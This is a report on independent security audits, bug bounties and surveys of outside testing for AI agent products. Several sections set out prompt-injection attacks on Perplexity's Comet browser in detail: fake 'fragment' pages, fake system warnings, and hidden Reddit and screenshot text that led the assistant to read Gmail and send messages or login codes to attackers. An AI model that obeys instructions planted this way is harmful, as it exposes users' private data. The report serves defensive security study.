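# Independent Security Audits and Bug Bounties for AI Agent Infrastructure

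## What is AI agent infrastructure, and what kinds of outside security check exist?

AI agent infrastructure is the software around an AI model that lets it act as well as answer. *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (2026), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of large AI developers, describes an AI agent as a system that uses external tools to perform goal-directed tasks for a user. A model on its own only turns text into more text. Other software fetches the web page, opens the mailbox or runs the command, and an attacker can break into that software or misuse it. In this report, a "vendor" is any company or open-source project that builds and releases such software, whether or not it charges money. Vendors make claims about their software's security, but few users can test those claims, so they rely on outside checks, which take several quite different forms.

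### One task, part by part

Suppose that a user who is signed in to email opens a long web page and asks an agent to summarise it.

The user's request goes first to the harness, the program that feeds the model its instructions, runs its tool calls and returns the results. The harness combines the request with the vendor's standing instructions and a list of available tools, then sends the combined text to the model. The model replies with text, in this case a tool call to open the page. The harness opens the page, adds its contents to the text so far and calls the model again. This loop repeats until the model produces a summary.

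An agent can often reach the user's mailbox before anyone mentions it. A browser agent works inside the user's own browser, where the email session is already open, so it only has to visit the right address. Other agents use connectors, many of which follow the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard that the AI company Anthropic introduced in 2024. An MCP server is a separate program that offers the agent tools such as "search mail" or "send message".

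An organisation with many agents and many connectors may put a gateway between them, so that each agent connects to one address instead of dozens. *GatewayBench* (Zheng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested seven gateways, including the open-source LiteLLM and Amazon's AgentCore. Some gateways give the model the full list of tools at the start, while others show it only the tools it looks up.

A sandbox is a closed-off environment that restricts which files the agent can access and which network addresses it can contact. If the agent runs a script while preparing the summary, the sandbox limits the harm a bad script can do.

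Finally, there are registries, where users download add-ons. A popular kind of add-on is the "skill", a folder of written instructions that often includes scripts. *Harness Engineering* (2026) examined the source code of eleven coding agents and found that nine can load skills and eight support MCP. According to *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (2026), a user approves a skill once, at installation, and its instructions carry an operator's authority from then on. The major community marketplaces don't require a security review before a skill is published.

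A given agent may lack several of these parts. A simple browser assistant has no gateway, and some coding agents reject MCP altogether.

### Ordinary flaws and prompt injection

Every part except the model is conventional software and has conventional flaws. A connector may fail to check whose mailbox it is opening, or a sandbox may leave a folder exposed. The security firm Trail of Bits bypassed the human-approval step for system commands in three agent platforms and could then run its own commands on the machine. Flaws like these can be serious, but engineers know how to find the faulty code, repair it, and test that the attack no longer works.

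Prompt injection is an attack in which text that an agent reads, such as a web page or an email, works as an instruction. Trail of Bits' *Using threat modeling and prompt injection to audit Comet* (2026) describes an example in Comet, Perplexity's AI browser. The testers built a web page whose text said that, to summarise it, the reader must first fetch three numbered "fragments" and then combine them at a further address. The first fragment redirected to Gmail. When the user asked only for a summary of the page, Comet's assistant fetched all three fragments, then visited the combining address with the contents of the user's email written into the link, which sent the email to the testers' server.

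A vendor can't simply patch prompt injection. It is usually compared with SQL injection, an old attack in which somebody types database commands into a web form and the database runs them. Programmers fixed SQL injection with parameterised queries, which keep the command separate from the data, so the database never treats the data as a command. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 article by David C for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, argues that language models have no equivalent protection. A model processes everything as one run of text and predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word). Developers can train a model to favour the vendor's instructions, or mark outside text as untrusted. Both measures lower the odds of a successful attack, but neither creates a boundary that the model must respect. David C calls such a system an "inherently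 confusable deputy", meaning a program with privileges that an outsider can induce it to use on the outsider's behalf.

The remaining risk is a matter of probability, and it can depend on odd details. One of the Comet attacks used a fake system warning that contained three accidental misspellings. When the testers corrected the spelling, the assistant recognised the warning as fraudulent and the attack stopped working, which no one would have predicted from reading the browser's code.

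The figures also depend heavily on the attacker, so two tests can give very different pictures of the same product. In September 2026 Anthropic reported that, on a fixed collection of 1,804 known attacks, an attacker with 15 attempts succeeded 1.0% of the time against its model Claude Fable 5.1. It also reported a much harder test in coding environments, where an automated attacker had trained on the same 40 scenarios and had 200 attempts at each. Without the safeguards specific to prompt injection, 57% of attempts succeeded. With them, 13% did, but the attacker still succeeded at least once in 36 of the 40 scenarios. Anthropic reasonably calls this test highly permissive, since real attackers rarely know their target so well or get so many tries.

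The Decoder, a technology news site, reported that attacks on browser agents running another Anthropic model, Claude Opus 5, failed in all 129 test scenarios. In the harder coding test, however, the attacker succeeded against Opus 5 in all 40 scenarios, even with safeguards in place. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) describes a model that resisted attacks in the chat itself better than attacks arriving through tools and outside content, which is how an attack on the summarising errand would arrive. Anthropic counts every web page, embedded document and advertisement as a possible carrier of such attacks. In June 2026, a researcher from OWASP, a software-security foundation, still called prompt injection an "unresolved problem", as Poireault (2026) reported in *Prompt Injection Remains Unsolved, OWASP Researcher Warns*.

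The infrastructure can stop some attacks even when the model follows malicious instructions. The Frontier Model Forum highlights what practitioners call the "lethal trifecta": access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to send information out. The Comet errand had all three. Removing any one of them, for instance by blocking the agent from the mailbox while it reads strangers' pages, would have prevented the theft. Some designs go further. CaMeL, for example, converts the user's request into restricted code and tracks where each piece of data came from, so that untrusted text cannot quietly redirect the agent's actions. Rules of this kind hold every time, but they limit what the agent can do.

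The choice of gateway matters for the same reason. Each tool comes with a written description, and Trail of Bits found that a malicious MCP server can plant instructions in these descriptions that reach the model before any tool runs. In tests with GPT-5.4, Zheng and colleagues found that indirect attacks succeeded substantially less often through gateways where the model looks up tools than through gateways that list them all. Almost all of the difference came from attacks planted in tools.

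### Seven kinds of check

The table lists the common ways to examine a product's security. The vendor does the first itself, and it is the baseline for the rest.

| Check | Who does it | Who pays | What they examine | What comes out of it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vendor's own test | The vendor's staff | The vendor | Whatever the vendor chooses, including code and designs that outsiders never see | An internal record, and sometimes a public summary |
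| Penetration test | Hired specialists, who attack the product as an intruder would | Usually the vendor, sometimes a large customer | A running system, for days or weeks, often without its source code | A report of the flaws they could exploit, which often stays private |
| Code audit | Hired specialists, who read the source code | The vendor, or a funder of open-source work | A named version of the code and its design | A report of findings by severity, sometimes with a fix review, in which the auditors check the repairs |
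| Adversarial testing (red teaming) | Staff, a hired firm or a crowd of contestants, often with automated attackers | Usually the vendor, sometimes a public body | How a model or a whole agent behaves under many hostile inputs | Examples of successful attacks, and often a success rate |
| Compliance certificate | An accounting firm or certification body | The vendor | The organisation's controls, such as who has access to what and how staff handle incidents | An opinion or certificate, such as a SOC 2 report or ISO 27001 certification |
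| Disclosure policy | Anyone who happens to find a flaw | Nobody | The products that the policy names | Private reports to the vendor, and sometimes a public notice with a CVE, the standard identifier for a known flaw |
| Bug bounty | Anyone who accepts the published rules | The vendor, for each valid report | The products and kinds of flaw in scope | The same reports and notices, plus payments to the finders |

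"Security audit" is a general term for a time-limited examination of a named software version by outside specialists, who then report their findings. Penetration tests and code audits qualify, as does red teaming when outsiders do it on the same terms. Vendors and testers use these terms loosely. For example, Trail of Bits calls its work on Comet an audit, though most of what it published is red teaming.

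What a security check is called matters less than whether it suits the weakness. A code audit is good at finding a broken permission check, and a fix review can then establish that the repair works. For prompt injection, the useful result is the attack success rate, which applies to a particular attacker and configuration and may be out of date after the next model update. A compliance certificate concerns the organisation more than the product, so a company can control staff access well and still ship an agent that leaks a user's emails.

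Unlike all of these, disclosure policies and bounties have no fixed end. They also don't guarantee that anyone competent will examine the system. A policy that offers no payment is often called a vulnerability disclosure programme (VDP). Either kind may include a safe harbour, which is the vendor's promise not to take legal action against researchers who follow its rules.

### Whose part did the tester examine?

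An agent sold under one company's name may depend on the work of four or five companies. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) documents 30 widely used agents, almost all of which run on GPT, Claude or Gemini models, regardless of who sells them.

HubSpot's Breeze is typical. HubSpot, a business-software company, supplies the platform, OpenAI supplies the model, and the customer configures the agent and decides what it may do without approval. The firm PacketLabs penetration-tested Breeze, but Staufer and colleagues found no published method or results. Even a full report would not cover OpenAI's model, outside tools, or the customer's own settings. Likewise, OpenAI's tests of its model give no evidence about HubSpot's permission checks. Staufer and colleagues warn that documents covering only the model may falsely reassure buyers and regulators.

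Even when one company makes every part of a product, testing one part alone can miss weaknesses in the whole. In Anthropic's harder coding test, a filter for cybersecurity risks diverted roughly 64% of the requests meant for Fable 5.1 to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. Every successful attack came through the older model. Fable 5.1 answered 2,826 requests, and none of those attacks worked. Testing Fable 5.1 alone would therefore have found no successful attacks, even though attackers could break the product Anthropic shipped.

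The first thing to look for in an audit is its scope, meaning the products, versions and kinds of flaw it covers. For example, an audit of a gateway is evidence only about that gateway, in the version tested.

### How independent is "independent"?

The independence of a security check is usually a matter of degree, though vendors like to use the word "independent". It depends on who chose the tester, who paid, who set the scope and who controls publication. The more of these roles the vendor holds, the less independent the check is.

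Perplexity hired and paid Trail of Bits specifically to test Comet's AI browsing features. The testers still found four techniques for stealing a user's email and reported them publicly. Working for the vendor can even help, because the vendor can explain its architecture to the testers, while an outsider has to guess.

The security firm Gray Swan tested Fable 5.1 with a fixed collection of attacks that it had built with British and American government institutes and with model developers. But Anthropic published the results in its own document, and it now requires outside evaluators to leave its blocking filters on. That requirement gives the tester less control over the scope, but it also brings the test closer to what customers actually use, so it is hard to call it simply a defect.

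The checks furthest from the vendor's control come from researchers who choose a product themselves and publish on their own behalf. Such researchers examined the Comet browser in 2025. One of the reports that Staufer and colleagues cite came from Brave, which makes a competing browser, so researchers who are independent of the vendor can still have an interest in the result.

Control of publication is the easiest of the four to overlook, because readers cannot see an unreleased report. Trail of Bits was testing Comet in April 2025, before the browser launched, but its account did not appear until February 2026. Staufer and colleagues searched the public record up to the end of 2025 for third-party testing of Comet and found none.

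## How many AI agent vendors have an outside audit or a bug bounty?

Most well-known vendors of AI agents claim to meet a compliance standard, and more than half give outsiders some way to report a flaw. Far fewer show evidence of an outside test of the agent itself. These findings come mainly from two surveys, one of 30 agents and one of 264 AI companies. Both relied on public information, so they would usually miss checks that vendors kept private.

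### Thirty prominent agents

The 2025 AI Agent Index covers agents specifically. Staufer and colleagues narrowed 95 candidates to 30 products that people can use for general tasks without engineering skills. Each agent had to be able to make at least three tool calls on its own and be prominent, for instance by having 10,000 online searches, 20,000 GitHub stars, or a developer worth at least $1 billion. The final list has 12 chat assistants, 13 business-workflow agents and 5 browser agents. They come from only 22 vendors, including five from OpenAI and three from Google.

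Seven of the authors filled in 45 fields for each agent, using documentation, company websites, published papers and demos up to 31 December 2025. Each author took charge of particular fields, so one person judged the same question for every agent. At least one colleague reviewed each entry. They didn't test any agents.

Eight of the 45 fields concern safety, including guardrails, sandboxing, outside testing and bug bounties. Staufer and colleagues found no public information for 135 of the 240 safety entries across 30 agents (56%). Business agents had the highest share of blanks (66%), followed by browser agents (60%) and chat assistants (44%). One of the eight fields records known incidents, and a blank there may mean there were none. Leaving out that field, which accounts for 22 of the blanks, lowers the overall share only to 54%.

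Compliance was the best documented of the outside checks. Of the 30 agents, 25 had a documented standard, such as SOC 2 or ISO 27001. Four of the five without one came from Chinese companies, which may comply with standards without publicising it. Some of the 25 may not hold a certificate, because the compliance field records what vendors claim and includes compliance with laws such as the EU's data-protection rules.

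Eighteen of the 30 agents in the AI Agent Index had a bug bounty or a disclosure policy. The Index puts both in one field, so fewer than 18 probably pay for reports. For example, its *Browser Use* entry has a "Yes" because the company accepts reports through GitHub, with no mention of payment. An entry can also omit a bounty that exists. The *Codex* entry, for OpenAI's coding agent, has "None found", although OpenAI has a general bug bounty, which the Index links from its entry for another OpenAI product.

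The results for outside testing were much worse. Staufer and colleagues found no information for 23 of the 30 agents. This field excludes general compliance audits, so a SOC 2 report doesn't count. Browser Use has one, but its entry for outside testing is blank.

### Why 23 and 3 don't add up to 30

The paper also lists only three agents with documented third-party testing: Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's ChatGPT and Codex. Besides these three and the 23 with blank entries, four agents are unaccounted for.

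The missing four are almost certainly ChatGPT Agent, Claude Code, Microsoft's Copilot Agents and HubSpot's Breeze, because the AI Agent Index itself mentions outside testing of each one. Its *ChatGPT Agent* entry, for instance, lists work by SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation. HubSpot and Microsoft report penetration tests but don't openly publish the findings, so the AI Agent Index may have left them out because the evidence was too thin to count as documentation. That wouldn't explain the omission of ChatGPT Agent and Claude Code, whose tests are about as well documented as those of ChatGPT and Codex. Those two were probably left off the list of three by mistake.

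The paper's numbers are also slightly inconsistent elsewhere. One chart shows 22 blanks for outside testing instead of 23, and 8 blanks for bounties and disclosure policies where the text implies 12. These differences don't change the overall finding, but they are a reason not to rely on any single figure.

Seven is therefore a better count than three of the agents with some public sign of outside testing. These agents come from four of the 22 vendors (Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft and HubSpot). But most of the tests were not security audits. The table shows what was tested for six of the agents. It omits the seventh, Claude, which runs on the same family of models as Claude Code.

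| Agent | Outside tester | What the test examined |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | SecureBio, Apollo Research, Pattern Labs and METR | The GPT-5 model's dangerous abilities in biology and hacking, its capacity for autonomous work, and whether it deliberately underperforms |
| ChatGPT Agent | SecureBio | Biological risks |
| Codex | Irregular | The ability to find and exploit flaws, attack simulated networks and evade detection |
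| Claude Code | Gray Swan (benchmark) | The Opus 4.5 model's resistance to attacks when it uses tools |
| Copilot Agents | Firms hired by Microsoft | Conventional flaws and common weaknesses of language-model software, with no findings on the public page |
| HubSpot Breeze | PacketLabs | A penetration test, with no published method or results |

None of the six AI Agent Index entries points to a published security audit of the agent. The tests of OpenAI's products mostly measured whether the AI could help someone do harm. The *ChatGPT* entry lists four outside testers, but none of their work would show whether a malicious web page could steal a ChatGPT user's email. Irregular's test of Codex measured how well it could attack other systems, not how easily an attacker could take it over. The Gray Swan benchmark for Claude Code comes closer to measuring that, but it tests the model more than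 the product around it. Only the Microsoft and HubSpot entries describe penetration tests of a product, and neither set of findings is public.

An earlier edition, *The AI Agent Index* (2025), covered 2024 and found that fewer than 10% of systems reported external safety evaluations, compared with 23% (seven out of 30) in the newer edition. These figures can't establish a trend because the earlier edition had broader entry criteria and included many agents from academic research groups, while the newer one concentrates on large commercial products.

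### A wider survey of AI companies

*Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (Piao, Li and Woods, 2025) studied 264 companies whose products rely substantially on AI. The researchers took the names from nine categories of product lists published by Gartner, a market-research firm whose customers use the lists when deciding what to buy. For each company, they looked for a security.txt file, a standard place for a website to list its security contact. They also checked the main bug bounty platforms and searched the web and the company's own site.

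In the sample, 40% of the companies ran a bug bounty and 16% had a disclosure policy without payment. Another 21 companies, or 8%, offered only an email address or similar contact. The remaining 96 companies, or 36%, had no public channel for reporting flaws, though two of them may have shut down. About a quarter of those 96 published some information about their security, so 27% of the whole sample had neither a reporting channel nor any public security information.

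These results are fairly close to the Index's. Of the companies Piao and colleagues studied, 56% had a bounty or a disclosure policy, compared with 60% of agents in the Index. Piao and colleagues also count the two separately, which the Index doesn't. About seven in ten of their companies with either one paid for reports. At the same ratio, about 13 of the 18 Index agents with either one would have a paid bounty, but this is a rough guess, since vendors of prominent agents may differ from AI companies in general.

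Only 8% of model providers, which develop the underlying AI models, had no reporting channel, compared with 68% of companies selling data-science and machine-learning platforms. Piao and colleagues suggest that attackers may find these platforms harder to reach than an AI app on the open internet, which would make a reporting channel less urgent.

Only 48 of the 264 companies (18%) mentioned AI flaws in their policies on reporting flaws, and some of those policies mentioned them in order to exclude them. Model providers were the most likely to mention AI flaws, at 48%. Companies in Gartner's "generative AI engineering" category were the most likely to mention only conventional software flaws, at 37%. Only 33 companies, one in eight, had a bounty with public information about rewards for AI flaws.

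Many policies also lacked detail. Piao and colleagues checked them for 15 standard elements, such as scope, rewards and response times. Nearly 40% of the companies covered fewer than six, and only 6% covered all 15. Policies that mentioned AI tended to be more thorough. Of these, 88% defined which products were in scope and 67% offered a safe harbour, compared with about half and 18% of policies that didn't mention AI.

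Piao and colleagues compare the 64% of AI companies that have any reporting channel with the 72% of Fortune 100 companies (the hundred largest American companies by revenue) that have a bug bounty. This unfairly favors the AI companies, because an email address counts as a reporting channel but not as a bug bounty. Only 40% of the AI companies have a bug bounty, so the gap is 32 percentage points instead of 8. That gap may be due more to company size than to AI. Many of the 264 AI companies are young, and a fairer comparison would use other software companies of similar age and size.

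### "None found" is not "none"

Staufer and colleagues mark an item "None" when they confirmed that it doesn't exist, and "None found" when they found no public information about it. They report the 23 blanks for outside testing as missing information, which leaves open whether a test took place.

The AI Agent Index survey shows that at least 7 of 30 agents, and possibly all of them, had some outside testing by the end of 2025. The claim on the Index's home page that 23 of the 30 "have no third-party testing" is stronger than the research supports.

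At least one of the blanks, the one for Comet, does not reflect what happened, because Trail of Bits published its account only after the Index's cutoff. Counting Comet raises the minimum from 7 to 8. *Lessons from Penetration Tests on Large-Scale Agent Systems*, which describes two penetration tests of proprietary agent products from 2025, also came out only in 2026.

Other tests may stay private permanently or be published only in outline. Salesforce's *Vulnerability/Penetration Report Summary* (2026) confirms that Agentforce, the company's agent product, has had a security test. Salesforce says the document covers the tests and their scope but gives no details of the flaws. The public page doesn't name the tester, so a survey couldn't safely count this as an outside audit, but it also couldn't list Agentforce as untested.

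Staufer and colleagues gave the companies four weeks to correct their entries and fill in any gaps. Only 23% responded in any form, and just 4 of 30 sent substantive comments. A company that had paid for a good audit would have had an obvious reason to mention it, so the silence is some evidence that there was little to report. The evidence is weak, though, because most companies didn't reply at all.

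Bounties and disclosure policies are easier to count than audits, because an audit can be kept secret but a public reporting channel is useful only if strangers can find it. Piao and colleagues searched the places where someone with a flaw to report would look, so many researchers would probably miss any policy they missed. Their figure of 36% with no public channel is therefore more reliable than the Index's 23 out of 30 for outside testing.

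Piao and colleagues identified ten companies that ran invitation-only bounties, whose scope only invited researchers could see. Other companies may run such programmes without announcing them, and a survey of public documents would not find those.

### The projects that neither survey covers

Both surveys favour established companies. The Index leaves out agents designed for a single field and development frameworks, which programmers use to build their own agents. Well-known open-source projects such as Aider, Cline, CrewAI and OpenHands were among its 95 candidates but didn't make the final 30. Gartner's lists are for corporate buyers, so free tools maintained by a couple of volunteers are unlikely to appear on them.

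Neither survey examined MCP servers, which is a particularly important omission. Twenty of the Index's 30 agents support MCP, so a user can connect a large company's agent to a small connector. The percentages for agents are almost no guide to those connectors. Staufer and colleagues warn that smaller agents may follow different patterns.

HackerOne, which hosts bounties for other companies, reported 1,121 customer programmes with AI in scope in 2025, a 270% increase in a year. That is many times the 48 companies in the Piao survey that mention AI flaws, but HackerOne was counting its customers in every industry, which could include a bank that added a chatbot to its website. The figure is good evidence that more bounties cover AI, but it is little help in estimating what share of agent vendors have one.

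The survey figures are also becoming dated. Piao and colleagues checked past versions of the policies and found that seven companies made AI-related changes in 2023, at least twenty in 2024, and more than fifteen in 2025 by August. If changes continued at that pace, the share of policies that mention AI flaws has probably risen from 18%. The Index's latest edition, according to its home page, covers only up to the end of 2025, so its figures predate nearly all of the agent releases of 2026.

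## What does an independent security audit establish about an agent product?

An audit can establish that specific flaws existed in a specific version of a product and, if the auditors retest it, that the repairs work, but not that the product has no other flaws. Even a long run of failed prompt injection attacks is weak evidence of safety. The best public example is Perplexity's Comet browser, because outsiders attacked it before and after its launch and published what they found.

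### From scoping to fix review

At the start of an audit, the vendor and the auditors agree on what to examine and how much the auditors may see. *AI Red Teaming Methodology*, a guide by the security firm Hacken, describes three levels of access. "Black box" testers see only what a customer or a connected program would see. "Grey box" testers also get some inside information, such as the architecture, logs and part of the source code. "White box" testers get the source code, the prompts and the configuration of the model and its tools. Hacken also wants the scope to treat the model, the agent, its tools, the login services and the hosting separately, because a protection in one layer may not protect another.

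When an audit's scope is being set, the vendor knows things that the auditors don't. OpenAI's *Patch the Planet* describes a programme of the same name that sends security engineers to open-source projects and begins each engagement in consultation with the project's maintainer. One maintainer quoted in Trail of Bits' *From the maintainers* liked this because the project could describe its earlier reviews and point to code that had received less attention. A vendor could also use that conversation to steer auditors away from something it wants to hide, so readers have good reason to want the scope published.

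Trail of Bits tested the AI features of Perplexity's Comet browser in April 2025, before launch. The testers began with a threat model, which describes what an attacker might want and how they could get it. They divided Comet into two trust zones: the user's computer, which holds browser profiles, cookies and browsing data, and Perplexity's servers, which host the chat and agent sessions. The assistant's tools for fetching pages, controlling the browser and searching the browsing history all move data between these zones. The testers looked for ways to make the assistant use these tools to fetch private data for an attacker.

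Some reviews stop at threat modeling. For example, 7ASecurity (2026) published a threat model of an agent product called Super Tanks that documents the product's existing protections and suggests ways to strengthen them. A threat model is useful to a vendor that can still change its design, but on its own it is not evidence of whether attacks succeed.

Testing supplies that evidence. The Comet testers found four techniques for disguising an attacker's instructions as text the assistant tends to obey: guidance on how to summarise the page, a security check, a system message, or a user message. They combined these into five working exploits. Like the "fragments" attack, each one stole the user's Gmail messages when the user asked for a summary. One exploit needed two pages. The first impersonated the user and gave the assistant "permission" to share personal information, and the second used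 that permission. Another exploit imitated a safety scanner that reported the content as safe while taking the email.

The auditors then rate their findings. In *AI/ML Security*, a description of its services, Trail of Bits promises a severity, a difficulty and an exploit scenario for every finding. Severity is the harm an attack would do, and difficulty is how hard it would be to carry out. Neither rating means much until the parties agree on what the product is supposed to prevent. OpenClaw, an open-source agent project, counted 109 GitHub reports labeled "critical". It had published 14 and closed the other 95 as invalid. Many of the rejected reports were complaints that the agent runs commands, which is what people install it to do. OpenClaw was judging complaints about its own software, so its count isn't neutral, but the examples it gives do look like misunderstandings.

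A thorough audit includes a fix review after the reported flaws have been repaired. This is fairly simple for an ordinary flaw, because the auditors can read the new code and run the old exploit again. It is much harder for prompt injection, where a small change to the text can make an attack fail. One of the Comet exploits, for example, depended on misspellings. If a reviewer had corrected them before the retest, the attack would have failed, and the reviewer might have recorded a successful repair although nothing in the browser had changed. An auditor who tried only correctly spelled text might also have missed the exploit in the original audit. A credible fix review for prompt injection therefore has to try many variants of each attack, several times each, instead of replaying one text.

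Trail of Bits says every engagement includes a retest, so it may well have retested Comet, but it didn't publish the result. Its public account also leaves out severity ratings, the version number and the number of days spent. It refers readers to Perplexity's own blog post and research paper for the fixes, and quotes Perplexity's security lead, Kyle Polley, who said the work "helped us identify and close these gaps before launch".

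### What outsiders found in the released browser

Perplexity released Comet on 9 July 2025 to subscribers on its $200-a-month plan, according to PPC Land, a marketing news site. Sixteen days later, engineers at Brave, a rival browser company, found they could take over a Comet user's Perplexity account.

In the attack described in *Agentic Browser Security*, Chaikin and Sahib hid instructions behind a spoiler tag in a Reddit comment. When a user opened the discussion and clicked the summary button, the assistant, without further input, looked up the user's email address on Perplexity's account page and requested a one-time login code. It then opened Gmail, where the user was already signed in, read the code, and posted both the address and the code in a reply to the comment. Anyone who read the reply before the code expired could log in as the user.

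Brave reported the flaw on 25 July, and Perplexity made a first repair by 27 July. Brave's retest on 28 July showed that the repair was incomplete. A further test on 13 August suggested that Perplexity had patched the flaw, and Brave published on 20 August. According to PPC Land, Perplexity's head of communications said "This vulnerability is fixed" and added that the company had worked directly with Brave on the repair. But Chaikin and Sahib later added a note to their post saying that further testing had shown Perplexity still hadn't fully stopped this kind of attack, and that they had reported it again. Perplexity's statement may have been honest, since Brave's own test a week before publication had also suggested that the flaw was patched.

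In late August, the security firm LayerX reported that a single crafted link could make Comet hand over email and calendar data. LayerX said, according to PPC Land, that Perplexity saw "no security impact" and marked the reports "not applicable". In October, testers at another security firm showed that hidden prompts could make Comet display phishing links. Perplexity later reassessed that flaw and raised its classification, according to ActiveFence's *Perplexing* (2025). The vendor and outside researchers therefore disagreed about severity at least twice.

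Brave's next finding concerned Comet's screenshot feature, which lets users take a screenshot of a page and ask the assistant about it. In *Unseeable prompt injections in screenshots*, Chaikin and Sahib describe hiding instructions in faint blue text on a yellow background. A person would hardly notice the text, but the software could read it, and the assistant treated it as commands. Brave reported the finding on 1 October 2025, one day before Perplexity made Comet free for everyone, and published it on 21 October. The next day, Perplexity's security team wrote that prompt injection "remains an unsolved problem across the industry".

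### Did the audit fail?

Before launch, Trail of Bits had already demonstrated the core of the attack that Brave, a competitor, found in Perplexity's Comet in July, within weeks of the launch. Perplexity had hired the auditors to look for this kind of attack, and they showed that asking the assistant for a summary could lead it to open Gmail and send private data out. Brave's version was more dangerous in one respect, because the attacker needed only a comment on someone else's website instead of a site of their own. Both attacks exploited the same weakness, which Brave's Chaikin and Sahib traced to Comet passing web content to the model without separating it from the user's instructions. Trail of Bits had recommended that separation.

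A better explanation is that the repairs were partial. If Perplexity had blocked the five demonstrated exploits but left the underlying weakness in place, an attacker could still have succeeded by changing the wording or sending the data out by a different route. Perplexity's record that summer fits this explanation. Its first repair for Brave's attack failed a retest within a day or so, and its second passed a retest but turned out to be incomplete.

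The case isn't conclusive, because nobody has published a rerun of the April exploits on the July browser, and all five may have stopped working by then. It would also be unfair to fault Perplexity for lacking a complete cure for prompt injection, since no vendor has one. Sahib argues in *Prompt injections in agentic browsers* that the later disclosures proved Comet was not an isolated case of bad security practice. Brave found related flaws in two other browsers, Fellou and Opera Neon.

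Perplexity could still have limited the damage. Trail of Bits advised giving an agent only the permissions that its core function needs, and Chaikin and Sahib asked why an assistant needs to open an email account to summarise a Reddit discussion. Requiring the user's approval before the browser opened the mailbox would have interrupted both the April attacks and the July one, regardless of how the model interpreted its input.

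Alternatively, the product and the attacks may have changed after the audit. Comet went from an unreleased browser to a commercial one in the three months between the audit and Brave's first report, and any update to the model or its tools in that time could have introduced a new vulnerability or reintroduced an old one. This explanation fits the screenshot attack best, because that attack bypassed filters that inspect a page's text, and Trail of Bits doesn't mention screenshots in its account. It explains the July attack much less well, because that attack relied on a weakness Perplexity had known about since April.

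Most likely, then, a partial fix explains what happened in July, and changes in the product or the attack played a larger part by October. Comet has kept changing since then. *How BrowseSafe Detects Prompt Injection Threats in AI Browser Agents* describes BrowseSafe, a detection system built by Perplexity, and the collection of realistic, messy web pages that the company built to test it. Neither the April exploits nor Brave's are good evidence of how the browser behaves today.

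### Three other audits

Audits of other agent software vary widely in effort. ClawBeat's *OpenClaw Completes Security Audit* (2026), a machine-written summary of the project's own account, covers Trail of Bits' examination of the OpenClaw harness under Patch the Planet. In *Security Update* (2026), Dholakia and Jaffer, the chief executive and chief technology officer of LiteLLM, report on an audit of their open-source gateway. Korczynski and Korczynski, of the security firm Ada Logics, reviewed 25 popular open-source AI projects at once, including the agent frameworks LangChain and LlamaIndex and the agent AutoGPT.

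| Software | Auditor | Effort | Findings | Repairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenClaw (harness) | Trail of Bits, listed September 2026 | 3 person-weeks | 24 flaws: 2 high, 16 medium, 6 low | In versions 2026.8.1 and 2026.7.33 |
| LiteLLM (gateway) | Veria Labs, spring 2026, with more work to come | Not stated | 1 critical flaw in the first notice | In version 1.83.0 |
| 25 open-source AI projects | Ada Logics, late 2024 to early 2025 | 4 hours of manual code review per project | 10 AI-specific flaws, without severities or project names | Left to the projects, after private reports |

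Most of the flaws the auditors found in OpenClaw sound like conventional software bugs in a new setting. According to ClawBeat, permissions sometimes failed to carry over between steps of an agent's task. The software sometimes checked one resource and then acted on another. A long-running agent could also keep its access after someone revoked it. Engineers can find and fix flaws like these in the code, and the project says it has fixed every one it could act on.

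The absence of critical findings offers limited reassurance, because a list of flaws usually leaves out risks that the developers chose to accept. ClawBeat's *OpenClaw 2.0 pours glitter on slow-burning security dumpster fire* (2026), a summary of an article in The Register, reports that OpenClaw 2.0 stores secrets unencrypted and has a sandbox for untrusted code but leaves it off by default. A user could install a version with all 24 repairs and still run untrusted code without a sandbox.

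LiteLLM's critical flaw is an example of what a careful reading of code can find. One optional login method identifies users by a long signed token. To avoid repeated lookups, LiteLLM cached each user's details under the first 20 characters of the token. Tokens signed by the same method begin with the same characters, so an attacker could forge a token whose opening matched another user's, and LiteLLM would treat the attacker as that user. The fix was to cache the details under a hash of the whole token. Most installations were never at risk because the login method is off by default.

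Dholakia and Jaffer credit this flaw to Veria Labs, but credit two high-severity flaws in the same notice to other researchers. One let any logged-in user change the gateway's settings. The other exposed users' password hashes (scrambled versions of the passwords), which an attacker could use in place of the passwords to log in. Veria Labs hadn't finished its audit, so it would be wrong to say that its auditors missed these two flaws.

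The security firm Obsidian Security later found a chain of three more flaws. Its *Breaking LiteLLM* explains that the chain let an ordinary user become an administrator and run their own code on the server, and rates it 9.9 out of 10 for severity. It isn't clear whether those flaws were already in the code that Veria Labs had examined. Either way, a company that read about the audit in the spring would have been wrong to assume that LiteLLM was secure.

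The next problem lay outside the gateway's own code. On 21 October 2026, attackers compromised the system that LiteLLM uses to publish new versions and released version 1.107.0 with credential-stealing malware (LiteLLM, 2026). The auditors could not have prevented this by reading every line of the gateway in the spring, because the malicious code didn't exist yet and arrived through the release process, which an audit of only the gateway doesn't cover.

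The review of 25 projects spent only four hours on each, or 100 hours in total, compared with three weeks for a single audit. Korczynski and Korczynski present it as a demonstration of what the bare minimum of effort can find. It found one AI-specific flaw for every ten hours of reading. One project joined system instructions and users' messages into a single string, with textual markers to distinguish them. It didn't remove those markers from what users typed, so a user could write a message that the model would treat as a system instruction.

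The reviewers did not say which projects their findings came from, so a developer who uses LangChain learns nothing about LangChain from the audit. Withholding this information protected users while the projects made repairs, but it also means that "included in an independent audit" would mean almost nothing for any of the 25 projects. In August 2026, researchers at the security firm Check Point disclosed 11 flaws in six agent frameworks, including LangChain, according to Callahan in *Agent Frameworks Fail Security Boundary Test*.

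A short list of known flaws can mean that few people have looked for them. Thirteen of the 25 projects had at least one CVE in the previous two years. Korczynski and Korczynski looked for signs of earlier security work on the other twelve and found none. The reviewers also set up fuzzing (automated testing with random inputs) for one project that had never had it. It has since found nearly 50 bugs, at least ten of them relevant to security.

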